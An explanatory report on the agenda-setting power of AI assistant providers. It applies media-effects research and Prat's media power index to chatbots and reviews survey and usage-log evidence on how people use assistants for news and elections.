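# The agenda-setting power of AI assistant providers

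## What agenda-setting power is and where an AI provider could exercise it

Agenda setting is influence over which issues or options people consider, as distinct from what they conclude about them. Communication researchers first studied it in newspapers and television news. It could also occur through AI assistants, which are chatbots and similar products, built on large language models, that people consult for information, advice and help with tasks. An assistant's provider is the company that trains or runs it and decides how it behaves. For example, OpenAI provides ChatGPT, Anthropic provides Claude and Google provides Gemini.

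### One ballot measure, four ways to look it up

Voters often have to decide on many measures at once, such as a local bond to repair schools. California's November 2026 ballot had 14 propositions, and Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) describes voters using chatbots to sort through the material.

A newspaper gives the voter an article and perhaps an editorial. Editors chose to run them, decided their page and length, and gave every reader of that edition the same thing. A search engine returns a list of links in an order set by the search company's software, but the voter picks which links to open and can see the names of the others. A social media feed may show nothing about the bond unless a friend or an advertiser has posted about it. *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, a Dutch study of news channels, describes such feeds as a mixture of personal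 news, journalism and advertisements whose ranking the public mostly cannot inspect.

An assistant answers with a few paragraphs of prose. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that the user no longer reads through result pages, because the assistant has already combined the web sources into one answer. Somebody or something has therefore chosen which arguments to include, and in what order, before the voter reads it. Unlike a newspaper reader, though, the voter can ask a follow-up question.

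It can be hard to name one person who selected an AI assistant's answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes how Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles Democrat, photographed her primary ballot and asked Claude how to vote. Claude declined. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude gave her voter guides, described each race and recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, for mayor as the way to stop a Republican candidate. Taylor supplied the political direction, outside groups wrote the guides, and Anthropic's training led to the initial refusal.

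### Salience, framing, defaults and refusals

For the founding study of agenda setting, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They drew names at random in five precincts and kept only people who had not firmly decided how to vote, presumably the ones most open to campaign news. Each voter named the main problems the government should deal with, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also collected the nine newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. They measured how much coverage each issue received and separated prominent items, such as front-page leads and television stories of 45 seconds or more, from minor ones.

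The voters' priorities matched the coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The two researchers were measuring salience, meaning how prominent or important an issue seems to people. They borrowed their hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about."

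Those correlations look more exact than they are. The paper's tables name only five main issues, and so few points can line up quite easily by chance. The study also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so it could not show that any individual had absorbed priorities from their newspaper. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove agenda setting. Voters and editors may have been reacting to the same events, though McCombs and Shaw argued that few voters had any view of the campaign except through the news. They also checked whether people simply attended to news about their own side. Among the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate, 18 of 24 comparisons showed a closer match with all the news than with news about the preferred party. Ten years later, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* still called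 the evidence mixed and the direction of causation disputed. It then reported experiments in which television news had more than minimal effects.

Whether any of this carries over to assistants is an open question, since an assistant writes a new answer for each person, while a newspaper prints the same front page for everyone. An early study of voice assistants, *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, asked 352 Dutch news consumers over seven days in October 2021 to list the most important issues. They got their news mainly from Google Assistant, Facebook or the news site NOS. The data did not support the study's hypotheses, but Google Assistant users were less likely than the others to agree on what mattered. Today's assistants are very different products, so this is weak evidence about them, but it raises the possibility that getting news through conversation spreads public attention across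 more issues instead of concentrating it.

*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field later widened from studying the salience of issues to also studying the salience of their attributes, which brought it closer to the study of framing. Framing means presenting the same facts so that some aspects stand out and one interpretation seems natural. The school bond can be described as money for leaking classrooms or as a thirty-year charge on homeowners, and both descriptions may be accurate. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a similar example in which an answer about regulation can emphasize either consumer protection and accountability or compliance costs and lost flexibility without saying anything false.

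A default is what a person gets without making an active choice. For assistants, this covers both the product preinstalled on the phone and the first option it offers. People often leave defaults alone. *Hey Google, What is in the News?* cites earlier industry research which found that most voice assistant users never picked their own news sources and let the software choose.

An assistant refuses when it declines to answer, or deflects, a question it could have answered. Users can sometimes get past a refusal. Chris Johnson, an Atlanta Republican whom The Philadelphia Inquirer also quotes, asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian and at first got no direct answer. When he told it to go by voting history, it gave him a name. Other users may stop at the first reply. Providers' rules also don't keep assistants out of elections altogether. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming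 political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates on the eve of the 2026 midterms.

An older argument about power also applies to refusals and omissions. Around 1960 the political scientist Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at whose preferences won when groups clashed over important decisions. He and his colleagues found that different groups won on different issues and concluded that no single elite ruled the city (Lukes 2012). Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses disputes that never start. They argued that a group also has power if it can shape local values, procedures and institutions so that public decisions are confined to matters that are safe for it and other people's grievances never reach a vote. They called this nondecision-making.

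The parallel with assistants is good but partial. If an assistant never mentions a cheaper alternative to the school bond, the voter has no disagreement to report and no reason to complain. But when a town council keeps an item off its agenda, the only body that could decide the matter never considers it, whereas a voter whose assistant omits the alternative can still learn about it from search engines, newspapers and neighbours. How much this difference matters depends on how many people still use those sources.

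Lukes added a third dimension of power, in which power shapes what people perceive and want so that no conflict arises. He also asks how anyone could tell the resulting consent from genuine consent.

### Where a provider can act

A provider can change what its assistant brings up, and how, in at least seven places. They run roughly from the earliest stage of building a model to the user's screen, and they differ a good deal in who can see a change.

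The first opportunity comes with the training data. A developer gathers a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and the model learns its associations from it, so a subject with little coverage starts at a disadvantage. Money also affects what is included. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's licensing deal with the publisher News Corp, and consider it inconceivable for now that small newspapers or bloggers could each make such deals with every large provider. Developers do not usually release full details of their training data. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish some information about it, but a general description is unlikely to reveal a particular omission.

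In post-training, the next stage, the company rewards some kinds of answer over others, which shapes tone and refusals. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are all trained to avoid political questions that could expose biases. Only the company's staff can see what they rewarded, so everyone else has to infer a change by comparing new answers with old ones.

Some providers also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec* (2025). The version cited here is dated 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has revised it since. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a "public reference point" that people can use to criticise the company's approach. When OpenAI presented an earlier version, it listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its aims. Of the seven places, this is the easiest to watch because anyone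 can compare two dated versions, although readers cannot tell from the text how closely the model follows it.

A provider could also set the agenda through the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before the user's first message. The provider can rewrite this prompt without retraining the model. Users do not normally see it, but Camargo notes that it may leak or that users may extract it. Strange answers can also reveal a change, as they did in May 2025 when xAI's assistant Grok began raising South African racial politics in unrelated conversations.

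A provider can also influence the agenda through its assistant's choice of web sources. Many assistants search the web and compose answers from the pages they find. The provider decides how that search works and which sites it favours. States United Democracy Center (2026) studied nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections and found that assistants sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A provider could choose to favour official sources. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, describes an experiment in California's 2024 election that used a chatbot designed to give official information from the state's voter guide. Users can check the sources an assistant cites, but they cannot see the pages it passed over.

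Agenda-setting through memory is probably the hardest kind for outsiders to examine. An assistant that stores details from earlier conversations can fit its answers to the person, so two neighbours may get different descriptions of the same bond without finding out. A researcher using a new account would get yet another. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on an MIT team studying such differences, which may come from the wording of questions as well as from memory. The team thought it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

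The last place a provider could exercise this power is in the suggested questions on an app's home screen. This is close to agenda setting in the 1972 sense, because the suggestions appear before the user has raised a subject. Users can read their own suggestions, but only the provider has the full record of what it showed to whom. There is little published evidence about the effects of these suggestions.

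Outsiders can detect some hidden changes by asking the same questions repeatedly. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a team that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost daily from July 2024 and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. Finding the cause is harder, and Camargo gives a short proof of why.

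A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, *P*. While the model is running, a provider can add a bonus, *b*, to a word's score, which makes its new probability proportional to *P* × *e*^*b*. If two candidates' names each start at 50%, a bonus of 1.1 for one of them raises it to about 75%. The provider can produce any set of probabilities *Q* it prefers by setting each bonus to log(*Q*/*P*), as long as the original model gave every word in *Q* some chance. A different model, trained to produce *Q* without a bonus, would give answers with the same probabilities. So no one can tell from the answers alone whether a tilt came from training or from a live adjustment; they would need access to the provider's systems or some other evidence. Camargo's examples are hypothetical, and the proof does not show that any provider does this.

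### Steering, lean and outside influence

Deliberate steering is a provider's decision to tilt its assistant's answers towards its own political or commercial ends. People tend to assume this is the cause when an assistant's answers favour one side, and sometimes they may be right.

A lean is a consistent tilt towards one side, whether or not anyone intended it. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) describes a Dutch regulator's test of chatbots as voting aids, in which one of the same two parties came out on top in more than 56% of cases. This could have happened by design or without anyone having thought about Dutch parties at all. Once a provider learns of a lean and leaves it in place, it is harder to tell whether the lean is intended.

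Outsiders can also exert influence through a provider. Camargo describes two hypothetical cases, one in which a government requires certain framings and another in which an advertiser pays to have its product named more often. Website owners can influence an assistant's answers without an agreement with anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points. The political scientist Yamil Velez told the newspaper that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

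A disclosure rule could reveal a government order or a paid placement, but it would not address a lean that the provider has never measured.

The central claim about assistants is that a provider whose product answers questions for a large share of the public can affect what people think about, believe and choose without forcing anyone. Formal models of influence try to make this claim precise. Sceptics reply that assistants have limited persuasive effect in ordinary use, so even a biased one would change few opinions by much. Another objection is that users notice when an assistant pushes a particular view, and complain until the provider backs down. Some also expect competition to limit a provider's influence, because people who distrust one assistant can switch to a rival or use several.

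## Theory: how control of an assistant could turn into influence

The argument that a provider could influence the public through its assistant has five premises:

1. Many people get information and advice from a small number of assistants.
2. An answer has room for only some of the relevant facts and options, so somebody or something has to select them.
3. What an answer includes affects what people believe and choose.
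4. The provider controls the selection.
5. Users cannot easily see what an answer leaves out, or why.

The second premise is hard to dispute. *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026), a podcast episode, contrasts the 40,000 results a search engine returns for Thomas Jefferson with the single answer a chatbot gives. The other four premises are matters of degree. An assistant has little influence if hardly anyone uses it or if its answers change few minds.

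### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

The security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist argue for most of these premises in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security). They expect assistants to have more influence than static content because an assistant responds to a person's own questions and worries. They compare using one to talking with a textbook's author instead of reading the book. Their main concern is advertising, and they ask whether an assistant recommends a hotel because it suits the traveller or because the chain pays for each mention, and whether an answer about politics might reflect a party's fee or the bias of the company's owners. The essay gives no example of a party paying for answers, so this is an argument from incentives. It also describes two things that could restrain providers. Companies that sell subscriptions need their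 customers' trust, and today's leading AI soon becomes a commodity that runs on any phone, which would undermine the first premise.

Others put more weight on ownership. An Atlantic article excerpted in beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots* argues that people who control AI products, such as Elon Musk, "now have a greater ability to manipulate how events are reported." Findlay (2026), in *What happens when we start asking AI instead of each other?*, worries more about opacity and wants outsiders to audit what each model "knows" before people accept machines as arbiters of truth. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a large survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion.

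Camargo adds a reason to accept the fifth premise. A complete ban on a topic can be detected, because someone who asks a hundred times never gets the forbidden answer. If a provider only makes one framing more likely, the other can still appear, so no single answer looks suspicious. The provider could even push harder on people who seem receptive. Camargo presents this as technically feasible and does not suggest that any current product does it.

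The fourth premise is less secure than it looks, since providers often don't choose what information their assistants pick up. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of an obscure one-person website that became a key source for chatbots' answers about the 2026 US elections. The owner had no bad intent, but the pages happened to suit language models, and some of their errors appeared in the answers. ChatGPT's citations of the site fell sharply after the Post raised the issue, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it less after the story ran, while Anthropic's citations rose. The declines suggest, but don't prove, that some companies intervened. If they did, the control in the fourth premise is more like an ability to intervene than constant supervision.

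Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his skepticism about AI claims, predicted in a keynote that "virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, will move to chatbots (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*). He put the wider shift about a decade away and called it neither inevitable nor necessarily good. He expected contested questions to stay with journalists. Providers may still have considerable power to set the agenda, because much of agenda setting lies in which uncontested facts come up. Narayanan also argued that publishers need chatbots to distribute their work more than an AI company needs any one publisher (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'*).

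In the same talk, however, he said he thinks that deliberate agenda setting by news media has backfired. He called The Washington Post's role in Watergate "an unalloyed good" but cited research in which similar efforts in the Trump era, with audiences already split, fed polarization and hastened the collapse of trust. A provider that pushed an agenda openly might also lose its audience. But the fifth premise is that users can't see an assistant's campaign the way readers can see a newspaper's on its front page.

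The philosopher Dan Williams expects assistants to move public opinion towards experts, though he calls this thesis highly speculative. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* traces the word "technocratising" to his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him as saying that social media shifted power to the masses, whereas language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion." The news site Hvylya reports that Williams builds on Dylan Matthews's argument that the technology brings people's pictures of reality closer together. According to Hvylya, Williams also concedes that experts make mistakes and that the range of views could narrow.

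In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) seems to disagree, since he expects AI to reduce experts' "intellectual market power." His example is the French scientist Didier Raoult, who promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 and answered doubters by pointing to his credentials. Both views could be right, since expert knowledge may spread while individual experts lose the power to demand deference. Some of the authority they lose may pass to assistants. The worry about providers remains, because if assistants draw people's beliefs together, anyone with an agenda has more reason to want control of one. Williams's hopeful version depends on companies continuing to find it worthwhile to follow expert opinion.

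Some writers go further and fear for self-government. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, consider proposals to have language models summarise public debate and aggregate opinions. They would keep the models out of formal democratic decisions but see good uses in the informal public sphere, where people look for information. A provider's choices would also matter most there. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and others, describes a danger that could arise without any provider intending it. As AI takes over more of the work in the economy, culture and government, institutions depend less on people and so have less reason to serve them. Steering by a provider is a narrower possibility that is easier to model.

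### One proposal, take it or leave it

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much someone can gain by choosing what other people vote on. In their 1978 paper, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, an agenda setter makes a single proposal, and voters either accept it or keep what they have.

Suppose a school board can put one repair budget to the voters, and the status quo is no repairs. The typical voter wants to spend $4 million, and the board wants to spend $10 million. The voter judges any plan by its distance from $4 million. Spending nothing is $4 million away, so the voter will accept any plan between $0 and $8 million. (At exactly $8 million the voter is indifferent, and the model assumes they vote yes.) The board therefore proposes $8 million, and the plan passes. Without being lied to or threatened, the voter ends up paying for twice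 the repairs they wanted and is no happier than with none.

A rival proposal of 4 removes the board's advantage, because the voter prefers 4 to 8 and the board can only match the rival by proposing 4 too. Even a rival proposal of 3, which is 1 away from what the voter wants, limits the board to at most 5. The board's power also depends on how bad the status quo is for the voter. If the status quo is −2, perhaps because the buildings are decaying, the voter would accept anything up to 10, which is as much as the board wants. If it is 4, the board can't change it.

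Romer and Rosenthal's model can illustrate how an assistant might influence a user, though they did not write about assistants. A user who asks how to solve a problem might get one suggestion that is better than doing nothing but suits the provider better than the user. The user may well take it. But unlike the school board, the assistant has no monopoly on proposals. The user can ask for alternatives, and an honest reply would be equivalent to the rival proposal of 4. Assistants also tend to list several options without being asked. A setter also has to know roughly what the voter wants to propose 8 rather than overreach at 9. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have a fair idea of what its user wants, while a newspaper has almost no idea what a given reader wants.

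An assistant could have more power than the board in one respect, because its users may not know what it left out. Romer and Rosenthal's voters know that they want 4 and can see that the board isn't offering it, so they can complain or elect a different board. Someone who has never heard of the cheaper plan can't do either. The model leaves out this case because it assumes that everyone knows every possible plan. It also has only one issue, so it can't represent the earlier stage that McCombs and Shaw studied, when people come to think about schools rather than crime.

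### Prat's measure of media power

To estimate a source's influence on an electorate rather than on one voter, we need to know how many people the source reaches and what else those people read. The economist Andrea Prat built a measure from these two things in *Media Power* (Prat 2015), and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Prat 2018).

Prat defines a media organisation's power as its ability to use biased reporting to make people vote differently from how they would have voted after fair coverage. He measures it by the largest lead an owner could overturn. An owner with a power of 0.2 could at most elect a candidate who would otherwise lose by 20 percentage points, while an owner with a power of 1 could elect anyone.

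The theory relies mainly on attention share. If a voter follows four news sources, each has a quarter of that voter's attention, and all other sources have none. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions over all voters, and an owner's share is the sum of the shares of all the sources it owns. Ordinary audience figures, by contrast, count a channel's devoted and occasional viewers equally.

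Nobody can know in advance how voters would react if an owner started slanting the news, so Prat calculates the most that the owner could achieve. In his worst case, the owner cares only about winning this election, not about profit or reputation. Voters are naive, meaning that they take each report at face value, and they don't leave a source when it becomes biased. The assumption about switching is deliberately harsh, and Prat notes that a minority of Italian viewers did move to other channels when Silvio Berlusconi was in power. At the other extreme, voters who fully understand the owner's motives ignore the biased source, and the owner has no power over them unless it owns every source they have.

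Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?*, give the shortest derivation. Suppose candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote under fair reporting. An owner with attention share *a* backs candidate A, and in the worst case a fraction *a* of the electorate follows. B's share falls to (1 − *a*) × *s*. The owner can at best bring this down to one half, so the strongest candidate it can stop has *s* = 1/(2(1 − *a*)). Under fair reporting that candidate would have led by *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Substituting for *s* gives

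power = 1/(1 − *a*) − 1 = *a*/(1 − *a*),

with a maximum of 1. In Prat's fuller model, this is the case in which each voter remembers a single news item.

Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, applies attention shares to an imaginary country of 20 million people split into three segments. Ten million people watch only one television channel (TV1). Five million divide their time equally between a second channel (TV2) and a newspaper. The remaining five million divide theirs equally among TV2, another newspaper and two online sources. The last column below applies the formula to the shares in the essay.

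| Source | People reached | Attention share | Worst-case power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV1 | 10 million | 50% | 1.00 |
| TV2 | 10 million | 18.75% | 0.23 |
| First newspaper | 5 million | 12.5% | 0.14 |
| Second newspaper | 5 million | 6.25% | 0.07 |
| Each online source | 5 million | 6.25% | 0.07 |

TV1 and TV2 would have the same television ratings, but TV1's viewers get their news from no other source. In the worst case, TV1's owner could therefore decide any election, while TV2's owner could overturn a lead of at most 23 points.

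Prat also computed the index for real American companies, using a Pew survey of news habits in 2012. News Corp, whose outlets included Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, scored 22 percentage points, Comcast 15 and Time Warner 12. A 22-point swing would have changed the result of almost every US presidential election. These figures assume that each voter remembers one item. They roughly double if Prat instead assumes the mixture of memory spans that would help the owner most.

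These indices are upper bounds, and evidence on actual persuasion lowers them considerably. Fox News reached some American towns before others between 1996 and 2000, and a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that its arrival raised the Republican vote there by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Prat calculated that about 91.5% of voters must have been immune to manipulation for the effect to be so small. With that correction, the indices fell to about a tenth of their former size, and News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election. The correction is itself uncertain. A later study of cable news implied an index for Fox News about six times as high, while research on newspapers found no effect. The estimates also describe a media landscape that has largely disappeared, in which the most powerful online-only source in 2012 was Yahoo News.

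### Putting an assistant into the formula

If 10% of voters use an assistant as one of five sources, its attention share *a* is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the ratio is 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. At worst, its provider could overturn a two-point lead, roughly a 51–49 result. If half of all voters rely on the assistant alone, *a* is 0.5 and the ratio is 1, so the provider could in theory elect anyone.

Between these cases, reliance matters as much as reach. If half of all voters use the assistant but each also follows four other sources, its attention share is only 0.1 and the ratio is about 0.11. A 10% share would be a little below the average of about 12% for the leading news organisations in the 36 countries that Kennedy and Prat examined with survey data from 2017. The BBC had the largest share in the study, at 34%.

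Naivety matters just as much. If only a fraction *v* of voters are open to manipulation, Kennedy and Prat replace *a* with *v* × *a*. If half of voters rely solely on one assistant and one voter in ten is naive, the assistant has a power of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. An assistant therefore has alarming power only if many voters both depend on it and are naive. There is some early evidence on naivety. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) warn that models under company or government control could become a powerful means of political influence, but they detected no persuasive effect when models conversed naturally, without instructions to argue for a side.

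An assistant is hard to count as a news source because much of what it passes on comes from other sources. Prat faced this problem with Google News and counted it as a separate source because an aggregator can favour certain stories by changing its algorithm. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that summarises other people's reporting. But if the assistant mostly repeats what newspapers reported, the newspapers keep some of the influence and the formula overstates the provider's. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, nobody has systematic evidence on whether people get equal information from giving different sources equal attention. If Schneier is right about the strength of dialogue, a minute with an assistant should count for more than a minute of television.

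The media owner in Prat's model also gives everyone the same slant. An assistant answers each person separately, so a provider could leave committed voters alone and concentrate on the undecided. Kennedy and Prat point out that attention shares should give more weight to voters who are likely to be decisive. An assistant that could identify those voters might therefore have more power than its average share implies. However, the formula assumes that rivals stay neutral, and no provider could be sure of that.

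For this report, the biggest omission from Prat's index is agenda setting in the strict sense. Voters in his model already know that they are choosing between A and B, and biased news changes their view of which is better. They don't forget an issue, discover one or drop an option from consideration. The index puts a limit on how far a provider could shift votes between two known candidates, but it doesn't measure how much a provider might influence what an election is about.

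Concentration also makes it easier for outsiders to capture providers, even those with no agenda of their own. In the Knight essay's example, a politician who wants to bury bad news has to compensate every outlet for the scoop it gives up, so capturing a few owners costs less than capturing many.

### Why a shared lean does not average out

An assistant's mistakes are a particular concern even though it may well be more accurate than most of the neighbours and relatives people have always turned to for advice. Separate people's errors partly cancel each other out, unlike a bias in one widely used model.

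Suppose the school bond will cost each household $100 a year. A hundred voters each ask a different neighbour, and the neighbours' guesses are typically off by about $20, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, the average of the guesses will be off by only about $2, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. Now suppose the same voters all ask one assistant instead. Its answers vary by only about $5 between conversations, but they are $10 too high on average. Each voter usually gets a better estimate than a neighbour would have given, but the average is still about $10 too high, and would be even with a hundred million users. If the vote is close, that shared error could produce the wrong result.

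The same thing happens in Prat's model. Suppose candidate B is the better one, and 60% of honest news items favour B. Voters choose the candidate favoured by most of the items they remember. If all sources are unbiased, voters who remember more items make fewer mistakes. If one source in four then reports only items that favour A, the share favouring B drops to 45%. The table shows the percentage of voters who choose A, calculated from Prat's formula.

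| Items each voter remembers | All sources unbiased | One source in four biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% |
| 5 | 32% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

Reading more removes random error but makes this bias worse, because voters can judge more accurately which side their slanted news favours. With unlimited memory and fair reporting, B wins whenever more than half of the honest items favour B. If a quarter of the sources are biased against B, more than two thirds of the honest items must favour B for it to win.

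A lean in an assistant's answers has the same effect whether or not anyone intended it. If assistants from several companies share a lean, because they learned from similar text or rely on the same web pages, a user who consults three of them gets much less of a check than three independent sources would provide. The one-person election site that Chua describes appeared in answers from more than one company's product. Prat allows for something like this by saying that like-minded owners can be treated as one group, with their attention shares added together. He also notes that a new source with a contrary bias may leave voters better off. A second assistant therefore helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's, but hardly at all if they are the same.

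The contrast with neighbours is easy to overstate. Neighbours watch the same television channels and belong to the same parties, so their errors are far from independent even without assistants. Whether errors are shared also matters mainly where many decisions add up to one outcome, as in an election or a market. Someone asking about a rash needs an accurate answer, regardless of other people's errors. And a shared error is in some ways easier to fix than a million separate ones, because a provider that learns of a lean in its model can correct it for everyone at once, if it wants to.

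## Surveys and usage logs: how many people ask assistants, and about what

By early December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom paid for it, according to an OpenAI press briefing reported by Bloomberg and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If each user is a different person, that is about one in seven people alive. The argument about providers' agenda-setting power assumes that many people get information and advice from a small number of assistants. This is plainly true for information in general. But only a minority so far use assistants for news and politics, where a provider's influence would worry people most, and most of that minority have other sources.

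### What a user count includes

A weekly user is anyone who used the product at least once in seven days, so someone who asked for one recipe counts as much as someone who consults it all day. The total can also include people who use the product only to write code. When OpenAI announced its first billion active users in July 2026, the number included users of Codex, its programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, which connects to other applications, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

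*ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT's search-like queries are now "roughly one-fifth the volume of queries of Google." Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison. The figure depends heavily on which queries count as search-like. A request for a birthday poem presumably doesn't count, but a request for help choosing a laptop might or might not.

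Several competitors report hundreds of millions of users, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). These counts are comparable only if they cover the same period, since a monthly count includes people who use a product just once a month. Surveys avoid this problem by asking the same people about every product. In a 2026 survey reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI. Only 49% had used any chatbot, so the average chatbot user had tried about two of these four.

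### News

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. Thirteen per cent said they used chatbots to get news. Searching for information was far more common, at 42%, and ABC News reports that 24% of Americans used chatbots every day. ABC describes the 42% as a share of chatbot users, whereas Pew's wording suggests that the 13% is a share of all adults. If the 13% were also a share of users, only about 6% of adults would be getting news this way.

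The wording of the question matters a great deal too. In August 2025 Pew Research Center asked Americans how often they got news from chatbots, and 2% said often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. A headline writer could truthfully have put the share of Americans getting news from AI at 2%, 9% or 25%, depending on which answers they counted.

The best international figures come from the Digital News Report, a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Its chapter on assistants, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 10% of people used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. In the youngest age group, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest.

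People who use chatbots for news tend to follow a lot of news already. Use was 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. It was also higher at the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. Most of these users presumably have plenty of other reporting to compare an answer with, which is evidence against the idea that assistants already control what they know.

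Only 20% of the public trusted news from chatbots, compared with 44% of users. People may use chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them through use, and a single survey can't show which. Since fewer than half of users expressed trust, the worst case in Prat's theory, in which voters take every report at face value, looks unrealistic. But distrust offers less protection against omissions, because users can't see what was left out.

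The Reuters Institute also asked how people use chatbots for news. Across 45 markets, 42% of users asked follow-up questions, 35% got the latest news, 34% had stories summarised and 33% asked whether a source was reliable. Agenda setting in McCombs and Shaw's sense requires the assistant to bring up a subject, and getting the latest news most clearly allows this. People who use chatbots for news are a tenth of the public, so the 35% who get the latest news this way are 3 or 4% of people. Somebody who asks a follow-up question has usually seen the story elsewhere, so the provider has more opportunity to frame it than to choose it.

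Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through to news sources from AI, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who don't use the service at all. Since 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news, the 4% amounts to more than four in ten users. The real share may well be lower, because people like to say they check things. Chatbot users who did click were more likely than search or social media users to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source.

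### Elections and politics

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,499 people in the UK about the week before the 2024 general election, which was held less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Up to 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to find political information relevant to their vote.

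Usage logs give much smaller numbers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week shortly before the post appeared in mid-October. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up 0.01%. This estimate is rough, because even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.01% would be only about 25 requests. The classification is automatic. Anthropic says Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of researcher-written questions about each one.

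Political conversations peaked after October. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The election share had therefore grown roughly tenfold in three weeks. In the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, it had only just passed 1%, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, although that figure covered all of Anthropic's products, including those that businesses build on.

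Most users in 2026 wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but Anthropic found that people asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding. Voters hear less about these contests from other sources than they do about any others. Robert Siebelink, a Californian, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by the prospect of researching 61 candidates for a single office. A provider that wanted to influence votes would find it easier in these contests than in a presidential race.

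Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used another Anthropic dataset, from April and May 2026, to test whether elections cause people to ask about politics. Eight states with enough data held primaries in May, and 22 others held theirs later. The share of conversations about politics rose in the first group and barely changed in the second, which implies that a primary raised it by about 20%. Similar subjects unrelated to elections showed no such rise. In these cases the primaries set the agenda, and people went to the assistant with a subject already in mind.

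Only 3% of the political conversations in that dataset ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation. But an explanation can also favour one side, depending on which facts it includes.

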